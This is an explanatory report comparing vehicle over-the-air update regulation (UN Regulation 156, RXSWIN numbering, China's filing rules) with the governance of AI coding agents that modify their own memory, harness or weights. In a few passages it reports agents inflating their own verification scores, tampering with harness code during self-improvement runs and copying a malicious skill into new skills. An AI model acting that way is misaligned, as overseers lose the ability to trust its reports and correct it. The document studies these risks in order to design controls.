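# Governing AI Systems That Schedule or Apply Changes to Their Own Software: Evidence from Over-the-Air Vehicle Updates

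## Software updates after release, and what an AI agent can change in itself

An over-the-air update is a software change that a manufacturer sends wirelessly to a product after selling or deploying it. In cars, the software runs on electronic control units, small computers that manage parts such as the engine, window lifters and wipers. Changing that software used to require a visit to a workshop, where a mechanic loaded the new version with dedicated tools. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (Halder, Ghosal and Conti, 2019) cites a count of 189 recalls in five years that were caused by software bugs alone and covered more than 13 million vehicles. Manufacturers wanted to send fixes remotely in large part because bringing cars in for such repairs is expensive.

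Some AI agents now change after release too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files or running commands, and the surrounding software, called the harness, carries them out. The harness consists of instructions, tools, memory and control code. A self-modifying agent can change its own configuration, memory, tools, dependencies, code or model weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). Unlike a car, which receives changes written by its manufacturer, a self-modifying agent may write its own, so it is more important to know who approved a change and whether anyone can undo it.

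### The stages of an update

To fix a faulty parking brake controller, for example, engineers change the source code and build it, which means translating it into a file of machine instructions that the controller can run. They test the file in simulation, on bench hardware and in test cars, and then sign it.

Signing starts from a hash, a short number of fixed length that a computer calculates from the whole file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. The manufacturer combines the hash with a private key, a number it keeps secret, to produce the signature. Each car holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If anyone has altered the file since signing, or signed it with another key, the check fails and the car should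 refuse the file. Halder and colleagues recount that Tesla introduced code signing after researchers took remote control of a Model S through its Wi-Fi. A valid signature establishes where a file came from and that it arrived intact, but not whether the file is any good, so a signed file with a bug in it still passes the check.

The manufacturer then begins a staged rollout, releasing the update to a small share of cars, perhaps one in a hundred, and widening the release if no fault appears. This helps only with faults that show up quickly and that somebody is watching for.

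In the car, the telematics control unit, which links the vehicle to outside networks, downloads the update package, verifies it and passes it to the right control unit for installation. Halder and colleagues list five properties that a package needs: authenticity, integrity, freshness, confidentiality and non-repudiation. Without freshness, an attacker could record an old, validly signed package and send it again, reopening a vulnerability that the manufacturer had fixed. Confidentiality is needed because the package contains the manufacturer's intellectual property. Non-repudiation means that nobody can later deny that an update took place, and it depends on tracking installations.

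A control unit with enough memory can install new software without switching to it immediately. The car keeps running the old copy while the unit writes the new one beside it, and the unit activates the new copy by restarting from it. To verify the update, the unit then recalculates the hash, runs its self-tests and reports its version to the manufacturer. If the new copy does not start properly, the unit restarts from the old one. Control units vary widely in memory, and one without room for a second copy has to overwrite its existing software. They also depend on one another so heavily that a failed update can leave the car undrivable, whereas a phone is barely affected when one app fails to update.

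The car automatically returns to the old copy only if the startup checks detect a defect. If a defect first appears three days later on a motorway, the manufacturer must decide whether to send the older version or a corrected one. A car with a freshness check, which rejects old packages to defend against attackers, will reject the older version unless the manufacturer signs it again as a current release.

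### The layers of an agent

In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort what a coding agent can change in itself into three levels. The shallowest is assets such as memory and skills, followed by architecture such as the harness, and then the model's weights. They argue that the deeper the change, the more decisions a single lesson can influence and the harder it is to trace or reverse. A finer division gives five layers, ordered from easiest to hardest to inspect.

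Configuration and instructions are plain text. Claude Code, a coding agent, reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. A user can tell the agent to add a line to it, such as an instruction to run the tests before each commit, and anyone can read or delete that line. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, describes such files as context that the model tries to follow, with no guarantee of strict compliance, while the program around the model enforces the settings files whatever the model decides. Editing a setting therefore changes what the agent is allowed to do, not just what it is likely to do.

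Memory holds what the agent has noted for later sessions, and a skill is a reusable procedure. Claude Code might note that a project's tests need a local database running, and it loads an index of such notes at the start of each conversation. Each note is easy to read, but a few hundred of them are hard to read together, since some are stale and some are contradictory. Deleting a bad item also doesn't always undo its effect. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, an agent copied a malicious skill into new skills it was writing, and the copies stayed in its library after the original was removed.

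Dependencies are other people's software that the agent relies on. Letta's *Mods*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Letta Code, gives a one-line command that updates an installed add-on package to its latest version. A reviewer sees only a new version number, but the update may contain thousands of lines of code that neither the agent nor its user has read.

Harness code controls how the agent runs. In Letta Code, for example, agents can write "mods", programs that run inside the harness with its full access. A mod can add a tool, change a command's arguments before it runs, rewrite a result before the model receives it, or set rules about which actions to allow. A programmer can still read the code, but has to work out what it will do. A change to the harness can also affect more tasks than a change to memory. Zhou and colleagues contrast a misleading memory, which affects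 the tasks that retrieve it, with a changed validation rule, which may affect every task that passes through the harness. Either change can be a single line, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how many tasks it will affect.

Weights are the hardest layer to inspect. In Self-Play SWE-RL, a training method in the survey, a model plants bugs in software projects and tries to repair them, and its weights are updated based on the results. The method raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software faults. Nobody can tell what the model learned by reading its weights, so the only way to find out what changed is to test its behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to the training task. Restoring an earlier copy of the weights is simple, but it also discards every later change, including good ones.

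### Proposing, scheduling, applying and approving

An agent "updating itself" involves four separate powers: proposing a change (writing it), scheduling it (choosing when it happens), applying it (installing and activating it), and approving it (deciding that it may happen).

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software is repeatedly delayed by a slow test step. It drafts a change to its own harness, schedules the change for two in the morning, when no work is running, and prepares a script to install it. The installer accepts only files signed by a release engineer, and the agent has no access to her key. The agent holds three of the four powers but cannot put the change into service.

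Approval is withheld from the agent because one mistake could produce both a bad change and the evidence for it. Say the agent made the test step faster by skipping the tests that fail. If it judged its own change, it would run the new test step, find that everything passed, and approve. Zhou and colleagues report this problem in experiments where agents gave their own updates near-perfect verification scores while performance in sealed deployment tests stayed low or got worse; keeping an external accept-or-reject audit improved results across six models. They also cite an audit which found that agents had tampered with the harness during self-improvement runs, and that some of those edits persisted in the ancestry of the best-performing version.

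Cars already divide the powers in roughly this way. A car downloads and installs its update, and its owner may choose the hour, but neither can make an unsigned file acceptable. This division is harder to maintain with agents. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so no prompt can loosen them. But Claude Code is the harness, one of the layers an agent might be able to edit, and the rules are secure only while the agent cannot change the code that enforces them.

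### Four controls

An approval gate is a point where a change stops until a person, test or authority outside the system being changed accepts it. A test that the agent can edit does not qualify, however strict it looks, because it is not outside the system.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version after a change has failed or done harm. It restores the software but does not undo effects outside it, such as an email the agent sent or damage from a car crash.

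Version attestation gives others checkable evidence of exactly which software or model is running. A version number on a screen is weak evidence, because faulty or malicious software can display a false one. A hash of the running software, signed by hardware that the software cannot alter, is much stronger evidence. For an agent, the model's name is also not enough to identify what is running. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that held the model fixed across 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code and found that quality still rose and fell with changes to the harness.

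Regulator visibility is what a public authority can learn about a change, and whether it can learn it before release, after release or only after harm. Vehicle law takes two broad approaches. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the safety standards. The authority then relies on later investigations and on recalls, in which the manufacturer fixes a safety defect and must report the campaign by law.

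### What current coding agents may change, and with whose consent

Research on agents that rewrite their own code largely builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025). It repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has a language model edit that agent's source code, tests the result on coding tasks and keeps promising variants for later rounds. Its score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The later Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines also select agents by their coding results. Zhou and colleagues assembled a collection of methods covering changes at every layer, with 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026. They caution that a curated collection with an incomplete third quarter cannot show how fast the whole field is growing. It is also uncertain how much the self-rewriting itself contributes. When one study gave the competing approaches equal budgets, evolved harnesses did not consistently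 beat a simple search over extra attempts, and their gains carried over poorly to new tasks.

Commercial products place tighter limits on what an agent can change. Of the 14 that the survey lists, 11 change only assets such as memory and skills, three change the harness, and none publicly documents lasting changes to its weights based on a user's own projects. One of several reasons the survey gives for this is the risk of encoding one customer's private code in a model that other customers share.

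Gemini CLI has the strictest consent rule in the survey, and its documentation confirms this. According to Google's *Auto Memory*, a background agent reads old sessions and drafts memory changes and new skills, but it cannot edit the active files. The drafts wait in an inbox until the user applies or discards them. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* date the inbox to version 0.42.0 (12 May 2026). Auto Memory is experimental and off by default, and the rule covers only what the background agent infers. The main agent can still edit the memory file directly when a user explicitly tells it to remember something.

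Claude Code takes the opposite approach to memory. The agent writes notes without first asking for approval, and this feature is on by default in local sessions. The user can read, edit or delete the notes afterwards, which is a form of rollback.

The rules for Claude Code's own configuration are tighter, and they depend on the session's mode. As Anthropic described them in September 2026, a write to a protected file, such as the agent's settings, prompts the user in manual mode and goes to a second model, the classifier, in auto mode. A mode for unattended work blocks all such writes, and a bypass mode allows them all. By November Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations under its health-privacy configuration. In an ordinary session, then, another model decides whether to approve a change to the agent's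 configuration, unless someone has chosen a different mode. It is debatable whether this counts as an approval gate. The classifier is separate from the model doing the work and does not receive the contents of files or web pages that the agent has read, which makes it harder to trick. But it is still part of the same product, and Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

The survey's product list does not include Codex. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a firmer barrier, in which the operating system makes the agent's configuration folders inside the project read-only by default. The agent has to ask the user before it acts outside those limits, though a setting can send the request to a reviewer agent instead. The reviewer denies actions it rates as a critical risk, and if the review itself fails, the action does not run. Users can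 switch off both the barrier and the approval requests. Codex can log each approval decision and whether it came from the user or from configuration, which would help anyone reconstructing events later, but log export is off by default.

The survey's description of Letta Code is out of date. It places the product among those that change only assets, but by December 2026 Letta was describing the harness as self-modifying and encouraging users to have their agents write mods. Claude Code has moved in the same direction, and its November documentation describes a protected folder for mods that the agent writes. Letta describes the human step as typing a reload command once the mod is ready, but a restart loads the file even without that command. Since a mod can contain permission rules, an agent could write some of the rules meant to restrict it. Letta's main safeguard is advising users to install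 or write only mods they trust. If a mod breaks, the program skips it and records the error, and a user who suspects a mod is causing problems can start Letta Code without any mods.

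## UN Regulation 156: approving the update process and numbering the software

Vehicle law requires prior approval for some software changes, but not all. The main international rule is UN Regulation 156, which entered into force on 22 January 2021. The Official Journal of the European Union (2021) published it in issue L 82 on 9 March 2021, but the legally binding text is the UN document, ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2020/80.

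*UN Regulation No. 156* covers cars, buses, vans, lorries, trailers and agricultural vehicles if they permit software updates. Manufacturers must meet its requirements when they seek approval in a country that applies it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, lists 61 parties, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. The list does not include the United States, which relies on self-certification, or China, which has its own rules on filing updates.

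The EU phased in the regulation, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. In July 2022 it began to apply to new vehicle types whose manufacturers change approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 it has applied to all new types. In July 2026 it reached new vehicles that leave the factory complete, again only if the manufacturer changes approved characteristics after registration. Vehicles that a second company finishes, such as motorhomes built on van chassis, follow in July 2029.

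### Why authorities certify a process

Under ordinary type approval, the authority tests a sample vehicle or has a technical service (a test organisation) do it. Later checks, known as conformity of production, confirm that the factory is still building the same vehicle. This works well for parts that stay as they were built, such as a steering rack that may not change in fifteen years. But the program that controls the rack could change several times a year.

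Regulation 156 has the authority examine how the manufacturer decides which updates matter. If the authority tested every update instead, it would spend much of its time on trivial changes and delay urgent security fixes. A further reason to examine the process, given in a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, is that an update to one system may affect other approved systems in the same vehicle. Manufacturers should therefore set up a software update management system, which is a documented set of processes for planning, checking, recording and releasing updates.

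A manufacturer needs a Certificate of Compliance for its update management system and a type approval for the vehicle design. It must submit the certificate when it applies for the type approval.

### What the audit examines

To obtain the certificate, the manufacturer describes its processes in writing, signs a declaration that they are in place and will remain so, and demonstrates them to the authority. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes this approach as very different from conventional vehicle regulation because it relies on assessing the management system and interviewing people. An auditor might ask an engineer to explain how she would find every car affected by a change to the brake controller, and then ask her to do it. The authority or technical service also tests a sample vehicle to check that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented.

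The regulation lists what the processes must achieve and largely leaves the manufacturer to decide how to organise them. ISO 24089, a 2023 international standard on software update engineering for road vehicles, gives more practical detail. In March 2025 the UN's vehicle forum adopted guidance that, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), maps the regulation's requirements to the standard. A manufacturer that follows ISO 24089 can show the auditor records it already keeps. A 2026 revision of the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, is still not mandatory.

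The certificate lasts at most three years, during which the authority can check the manufacturer at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. The manufacturer must report changes to its processes that affect the certificate, and the authority decides whether they require new checks. Existing vehicle approvals stay valid when a certificate expires, so a lapse mainly hurts a manufacturer that wants to launch new vehicle types.

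### What happens before an update goes out

Suppose a manufacturer wants the lane-keeping function to steer more gently in cars that people already own. Its engineers first have to identify which systems the change could affect. The lane-keeping program gets the lane's position from a camera and uses the same motor as the power steering, so the engineers need to consider the program, the camera and the power steering together.

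Manufacturers also have to identify the target cars and confirm that the update is compatible with each car's last known hardware and software. This record may be out of date, for example if a garage has replaced the steering unit and the car has not reported the change.

The manufacturer then decides whether the update affects anything an authority has approved, and the rest of the regime depends on that decision. It has to consider whether the update alters parameters that define an approved system, whether the original test results still cover the changed vehicle, and whether the update adds, alters or enables functions. Enabling counts because a car can leave the factory with a function switched off, and a later update might turn on something that nobody tested for approval. A separate assessment covers other systems the car needs for safe operation and any change in what the car can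 do since its owner registered it.

If the gentler steering does affect the approval, the manufacturer must take the change to the approval authority. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, describes the outcome as either an extension, which widens the existing approval to cover the changed vehicle, or a new approval. Under Regulation 156's procedure for its own approvals, for example, the manufacturer notifies the authority of the modification. The authority may conclude that the vehicle still complies or require a further test report, and it then confirms, extends or refuses the approval.

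Type approval did not necessarily settle whether a manufacturer could update an individual car already on the road. Zastrow pointed out in 2021 that national registration laws still needed harmonising before manufacturers could send approval-relevant updates to registered vehicles.

If the manufacturer concludes that the update does not affect any approval, it can release the update without asking the authority. It still has to keep a record. For every update, whether or not it went to an authority, the record has to state:

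- the purpose of the update and which systems or functions it may affect
- which of those systems have type approval, and whether the update affects their compliance or their approval parameters
- whether the manufacturer sought approval
- how and under what conditions the update may run, with confirmation that it is safe and secure and has passed verification and validation

The manufacturer also lists the target vehicles and documents the configuration of approved systems before and after the change.

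Finally, the vehicle user must be able to learn about the update before it runs. The information includes the update's purpose, any changes to the car's functions, the expected installation time, which functions will be unavailable during installation, and any instructions for installing it safely. These provisions do not require the user's consent. The definition of "vehicle user" includes fleet managers' staff, authorised technicians and the manufacturer's own employees, so the duty, read literally, does not guarantee that the driver will hear about the change.

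### Installing the update safely

The vehicle type must meet its own requirements, the first of which is to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. The regulation requires reasonable prevention, not certainty, and does not prescribe a technique. Code signing is one way to meet this requirement.

The car may start installing an update only if it has enough power to finish the installation and to reverse it if it fails. Otherwise, the battery could run out during recovery and leave the steering controller with an incomplete program.

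If installing an update could affect safety, the manufacturer must use technical means to ensure the vehicle is in a state where the update can be installed safely, so an on-screen warning would not be enough. If installing during driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will prevent the car from being driven and stop the driver from using functions that could interfere. Updates that need skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor afterwards, can proceed only when a qualified person is present or in control of the process.

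If installation fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which the regulation defines as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. The second option allows for control units that lack the memory to keep the old version. If an update to such a unit fails, the car may have to stay parked until a technician arrives, which can still satisfy the regulation.

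Both options concern failed or interrupted installations, so the duty to restore the previous version does not cover a defect that appears only after a successful installation. The regulation's technical requirements also do not include a staged rollout, so a manufacturer may send an update to every target car at once if its own checks support that.

### The number on the steering software

The regulation is also meant to make the approved software identifiable. An RXSWIN is an identification number for the software that matters to approval under a given UN regulation. The X stands for that regulation's number, so steering equipment, which falls under UN Regulation 79, has an R79SWIN. The manufacturer chooses the identification number.

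For example, a car's R79SWIN might be 0007 and cover version 4.2 of the steering controller's software and version 2.9 of the camera's. The manufacturer first sends an update that corrects the wording of an entry in the steering controller's fault log. The controller moves to version 4.3, but the approved steering behaviour has not changed, so the number stays at 0007. The manufacturer then sends the gentler lane-keeping as version 5.0. This change leads to an extension of the steering approval, so the R79SWIN has to change, perhaps to 0008.

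The manufacturer keeps a register for each number, which authorities can audit. It describes all the software relevant to the number before and after each update, including the versions and their integrity validation data, such as hashes. For 0007, it would list version 4.2 with its hash, then version 4.3 with a different hash. The manufacturer must also have a process for checking that the software on a component matches the register for the number.

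An inspector reads the number by connecting a device to the car's diagnostic port, the socket that garages use to read fault codes. A manufacturer that chooses not to store RXSWINs in the car must declare the relevant software versions to the approval authority, update that declaration whenever a declared version changes, and make the versions readable through the port.

The inspector can use the number 0007 to identify which approved state of the steering software the car reports, but not whether the car is running version 4.2 or 4.3, since both carry the same number. To find out, she would need the individual software versions and the register. She also cannot tell from the number what an update changed, whether the manufacturer was right to leave the number unchanged, or whether software outside the steering approval has changed.

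The software identification number is only moderately strong evidence of which version a car is running. The manufacturer has to protect the number against unauthorised modification and explain the protection to the authority in confidence. But the regulation does not require the car to calculate the number from the running software, so an old number could in principle remain after the software changes. Checking the installed program's hash against the register would reveal a mismatch, although this takes more work than plugging in a reader. The scheme also relies on the software staying fixed between releases, whereas an agent that adds to its memory every day keeps changing.

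### The 01 series and the arguments over it

The UN amends its vehicle regulations in numbered series, counting the original text as 00. The 01 series of Regulation 156 revises the rules on RXSWINs. It began as a French proposal, which GRVA, the UN's working party on automated and connected vehicles, adopted in June 2025 subject to further review. GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025) records that GRVA noted but did not adopt an alternative from OICA, the international association of carmakers.

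The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body above GRVA, passed the 01 series in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) reports that 42 of the 43 parties present voted in favour and none voted against. The UN notice *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026) confirms that no party applying the regulation objected within six months, and that the amendments have bound all of them since 4 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a manufacturer may need to change its management system to comply, so the certificate and the signed declaration must now name the series they cover.

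The forum also added common provisions on software identification to a shared reference document, the Consolidated Resolution on the Construction of Vehicles. Each technical regulation, including the one on steering, is meant to refer to them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *RE3* (2025), one added provision requires the manufacturer to let the technical service uniquely identify all hardware and software that influences performance in an approval test, and to append this information to the test report. An auditor who later suspects that steering software has changed can then check it against the exact versions recorded for the car that passed.

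This only works once the individual regulations adopt the wording, which is taking time. A 2026 proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would insert the provisions into Regulation 79 and a dozen others. The approval form for steering would state the R79SWIN, whether the car stores it, and which parameters an inspector needs to look up. In September GRVA asked for *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*, which corrects the proposal, to be resubmitted as an official document at its next session.

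The same proposal also deals with cars already on the road. These may need different software from new cars if the steering rules become stricter after they go on sale, or if the factory switches to a new steering motor. The proposal would let manufacturers obtain approvals that distinguish the two groups, without repeating tests where they can avoid it. It would also make clear that production does not count as definitively over if the manufacturer still intends to seek extensions for registered cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the UN group's November 2025 action plan, the underlying difficulty is that a vehicle now has to be shown to comply at specific points in its life, not only when it reaches the market.

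At a February 2026 meeting on noise regulations, OICA's representative questioned the value of adding RXSWIN provisions to every regulation and warned of circular references with Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but leaving the provisions out also creates problems. In *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*, Japan asked whether manufacturers can carry out approval-relevant updates under regulations that do not refer to the common provisions. It also asked whether a manufacturer may assign an RXSWIN when it extends an older approval to the 01 series.

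Under one interpretation, from a paper on the 01 series summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, an update to registered vehicles requires an RXSWIN for every type approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update process, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for that system. Our lane-keeping change might therefore require an RXSWIN for braking as well as steering, if the engineers had to assess both.

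The paper also proposes deleting the duty to declare each new software version, on the grounds that manufacturers now declare versions under each relevant regulation. This may remove some duplicate paperwork, but for cars that do not store an RXSWIN, the duty is one of the few ways an authority learns of a version change that the manufacturer considers irrelevant to approval. If the replacement declarations cover only changes that lead to an extension of the approval, authorities will learn of fewer version changes.

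### When the manufacturer misclassifies a change

The main objection to Regulation 156 is that manufacturers decide which of their own updates need approval, even though the approval itself rightly comes from outside the company. Extending an approval takes time and may require new tests, so a manufacturer in a hurry has a reason to classify a change as minor.

Defenders of the system can point to its audits and records. A manufacturer that wrongly decides an update is irrelevant must still record which approved systems the update may affect and whether it sought approval. The register should contain the hashes of the old and new software. Authorities can obtain these records for market surveillance, recalls and periodic inspections, and a manufacturer that doesn't follow the required processes could lose its certificate. That loss would be serious because the same certificate supports all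 the manufacturer's new type approvals.

Suppose the engineers wrongly record the gentler lane-keeping as having no effect on the steering approval. The R79SWIN stays at 0007. An inspector who plugs in a reader sees the number she expects, so the routine check does not reveal the error. Two years later, an auditor arrives to renew the certificate and looks at a sample of updates. If the sample includes this one, she finds a plausible explanation in its entry. To discover the error, she would have to doubt that explanation, compare the new software's behaviour with the original test report, and perhaps have the car tested again.

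An honest mistake is especially hard to find this way, because the record repeats the assumption that caused it. If the engineers overlooked the effect on steering in sharp bends, the file will not mention sharp bends. A dishonest manufacturer might leave out something it knows. In either case, the records are most useful after a crash, a complaint or an odd test result has drawn attention to a particular update. The authority can then establish what changed, when, in which cars and on whose reasoning, which would be very difficult without the register.

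The reply to the objection is therefore good on investigation and deterrence but much weaker on prevention, because a misclassified update reaches vehicles on the road before an audit can catch the error. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often audits catch such errors, since the regulation does not require authorities to publish their findings.

Countries applying the UN rules recognise one another's type approvals, and a manufacturer may deal with several authorities. Japan asked in 2026 whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval should have access to the manufacturer's register. Without that access, an authority investigating a car on its own roads could have the R79SWIN but no direct way to look up which software it refers to.

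Germany raised a related case in March 2026. One authority had certified a manufacturer's management system, and another had granted the type approval, relying on an audit it had not carried out. This caused problems with assessment and enforcement, and Germany proposed that the same authority do both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom replied in April that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation and that the change would have huge consequences for companies using several authorities. It preferred to keep the arrangement voluntary and add rules for exchanging information.

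Exchanging information would be less disruptive, but it would have to include the audit findings and the register, because the second authority could learn very little from the certificate alone about how the manufacturer classifies updates. In May both countries joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in submitting a proposal on the requirements for approval authorities, and in September the UN group was still reviewing proposals on the subject.

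## China's rules: filing updates with the regulator before release

Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer that decides an update needs no approval keeps the record of that decision in its own files. China's current rules require the manufacturer to send a record of every update to two regulators before release. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides which vehicles may go on sale. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees recalls, so it looks for defects in cars people already own.

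### How the filing duty grew

SAMR issued its notice on 25 November 2020. According to 42HOW's *OTA and recall regulations are becoming more stringent*, manufacturers had to file their updates with SAMR's Quality Development Bureau, and had until 31 December to file those released since 1 January that year. SHINE's *Regulator targets OTA technology* reported that the duty applies to importers as well as companies that build cars in China.

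SAMR's instructions for its form (市场监管总局, *汽车远程升级（OTA）安全技术评估信息表填写指南*, 2021) call for the reason for the update, the vehicles it will reach, and the number of complaints and claims the manufacturer received about the same function or problem before release. Each report also has a serial number, such as ABC-2020-3 for ABC's third public release of 2020.

MIIT added its own filing requirement in 2021. According to the ministry's explanation, published in the trade newspaper 中国电子报 as *开展准入管理 推动智能网联汽车产业创新发展* (2021), manufacturers must file before they carry out an update. If the update changes the vehicle's technical parameters, manufacturers must first complete the procedure for changing an approved product. They may not add or update automated driving functions without approval.

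On 15 April 2022, MIIT's equipment centre issued a notice setting out how to file. *汽车软件在线升级的监管现状及合规建议*, from the law firm 观韬, explains that the notice covers manufacturers, their updatable vehicles and each update. The centre graded updates by their effects, according to 42HOW's *MIIT requires OTA filing management, auto companies can no longer act arbitrarily*. If an update did not change performance in areas such as safety, environmental protection, energy use or theft protection, the manufacturer could release it immediately after filing.

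### Four classes of update

MIIT and SAMR combined their approaches in a joint notice, No. 45 of 2025. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall* dates the notice to 25 February. MIIT's explanation of the notice, 中国电子报's *推动智能网联汽车产业持续健康发展* (2025), describes four classes of update. The table shows how these classes apply to a function that changes lanes on motorways.

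| What the update does | Class | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Redraws the lane-change animation on the screen | No change to the main technical parameters | File with both regulators, then release |
| Lets the car change lanes without asking the driver to confirm | Changes the main technical parameters | Obtain MIIT's permission for the product change and file, then release |
| Lets the driver stop supervising on some roads | Automated driving | Obtain permission under the rules for market access, and file |
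| Stops the car from moving into an occupied lane | Repairs a safety defect | Carry out a recall, and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars |

China rates driving automation from level 0 to level 5 and counts a function as automated driving from level 3, where the car drives itself under set conditions. At level 2, which the rules call combined driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

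The 2025 notice also lengthened the list of main technical parameters. In an August 2024 draft, *关于进一步加强智能网联汽车准入、召回及软件在线升级管理的通知*, 工业和信息化部 and 市场监管总局 asked manufacturers to state whether the driver or the car starts a lane change and whether the driver has to confirm it. The final list has separate entries for lane changes with and without confirmation. Removing the confirmation step therefore now changes a listed parameter, though a manufacturer might once have treated it as a refinement. For models already approved, manufacturers had until 1 June 2025 to send both regulators the additional parameters and supporting evidence.

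### A lane-change update from filing to release

A car might find a gap in motorway traffic but wait for the driver to tap the indicator before changing lanes. If its manufacturer wanted to remove the need for that tap, the driver would still have to supervise, so the function would remain at level 2.

The engineers first work out which systems and control units the change affects. They then test it, which may involve simulation, closed tracks and public roads, according to the notice's attached technical guide, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*. They also have to check that the car can still detect when the driver has stopped paying attention, which is more important once the driver no longer has to approve each manoeuvre.

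Because the update changes a listed parameter, the manufacturer applies to MIIT for permission to change the product. This is an external approval gate, but the evidence may come from the manufacturer itself. When a manufacturer applies to sell a new model and no national standard covers a particular test, MIIT accepts the company's own report, based on its own specification, with a signed commitment that the material is truthful.

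Once it has permission, the manufacturer files the update through MIIT's online system and again through SAMR's data platform. The filings cover the update's purpose, the impact assessment, the systems and functions affected, the changed parameters and the release details. Each update also needs a unique identifier, such as its own software version. This identifier is more precise than the RXSWIN, which can stay the same through several versions of the steering software.

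Before installation, the manufacturer must tell the vehicle user what the update is for, what will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. The user must then confirm the update, whereas Regulation 156 requires only that the user be informed. The car must be in a safe state during installation, and the manufacturer must tell the user the result afterwards.

The manufacturer must keep the original and updated versions, protect the versions on the car against tampering and make them readable through a standard electronic interface. An inspector can therefore compare the version a car reports with the one in the filing. This is useful evidence of what is running, though weaker than a signed hash. Under the guide, the manufacturer keeps old versions so that updates are traceable, but the section on updates does not require it to restore them if the new lane-change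 software turns out to be worse, or to roll out updates in stages.

If a car later crashes while the assistance system is in use, the manufacturer must report it within 48 hours, or within 24 if the crash killed or injured someone or had a major social impact. Under the notice's reporting annex, *智能网联汽车产品事件事故报告主要内容*, the report includes the car's software update history, so investigators can see whether the lane-change update preceded the crash.

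### Repairs presented as improvements

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect may be tempted to avoid a recall by sending the repair as an ordinary improvement. Owners may not know that anything has changed. 42HOW's *Can car companies no longer OTA as they please in the future?* reports that in August 2021 the owner of a GAC Toyota iA5 complained to SAMR that the company had secretly reduced the usable battery capacity of many cars and capped their power at 60%. This was one owner's allegation, but owners who notice such a change cannot easily tell whether the company is hiding a battery fault.

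The 2025 rules forbid manufacturers from using updates to conceal defects or evade responsibility, and require defect repairs to follow the recall procedure. The 2024 draft assigned SAMR to assess filings and carry out inspections for this purpose. Under the recall rules, 市场监管总局's *缺陷汽车产品召回管理条例实施办法* (2015), anyone may report a possible defect to the market regulators, so SAMR can compare a filing with these reports. If a manufacturer describes an update as improving brake feel while SAMR holds 200 complaints of brake failure, an official has good reason to open an investigation. The manufacturer must also answer a question about earlier complaints on the form, so it must either reveal the pattern or give a false answer that SAMR can check.

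The duty to stop sales discourages manufacturers from labelling updates as recalls. The Standard's *China mandates regulatory approvals for autonomous driving software upgrades* notes that a manufacturer planning a recall by update must immediately stop making and selling the defective cars. This protects new buyers, but it makes an honest recall far more expensive than one mislabelled as an improvement. The system also depends on manufacturers filing their updates. An inspector could still discover an unfiled update, but would have to read the software version from a car and find no matching record.

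### Releasing early and correcting often

A manufacturer can also sell a car with unfinished software and improve it through frequent updates, leaving customers to discover the faults. The 2025 rules address this mainly by requiring testing before release and a new filing for each update. Neither MIIT's explanation nor the guide sets a maximum number of updates.

MIIT repeated the demand for full testing at a meeting with nearly 60 industry representatives on 16 April 2025, according to SMM's *MIIT* (2025). In August, MIIT and the State Administration for Market Regulation published a draft that would forbid manufacturers to release inadequately tested versions or to update without filing (市场监管总局、工业和信息化部, 2025). The consultation ran until 15 September, as Lexis China's *Two Departments to Enhance Regulation in Recall and Production Consistency* (2025) reported.

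SAMR also runs "sandbox supervision", in which manufacturers test new technology in depth after a model has received market approval. *关于试行汽车安全沙盒监管制度的通告* (市场监管总局, 2022) introduced it as a voluntary trial. The 2025 guide directs manufacturers to use it for driver-assistance systems early in a model's sales. According to MIIT's explanation of the notice, the tests normally last no more than 24 months. The tests may uncover rare hazards that earlier ones missed, but customers are already driving the cars while they run.

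National standards now add to the notices. GB 44496-2024 is a mandatory standard that sets general technical requirements for vehicle software updates. ResearchInChina's *Smart Car OTA Industry Report* gives 1 January 2026 as the starting date for both this standard and a recommended one on recalls by update. In September 2026 the market regulator announced GB/T 48140-2026, a recommended standard on managing software quality and defects. According to *汽车软件告别“先上线后打补丁”，新国标倒逼质量管控前移* (董楠, 2026), it covers software from the analysis of requirements, long before there is an update to file, through release to recall.

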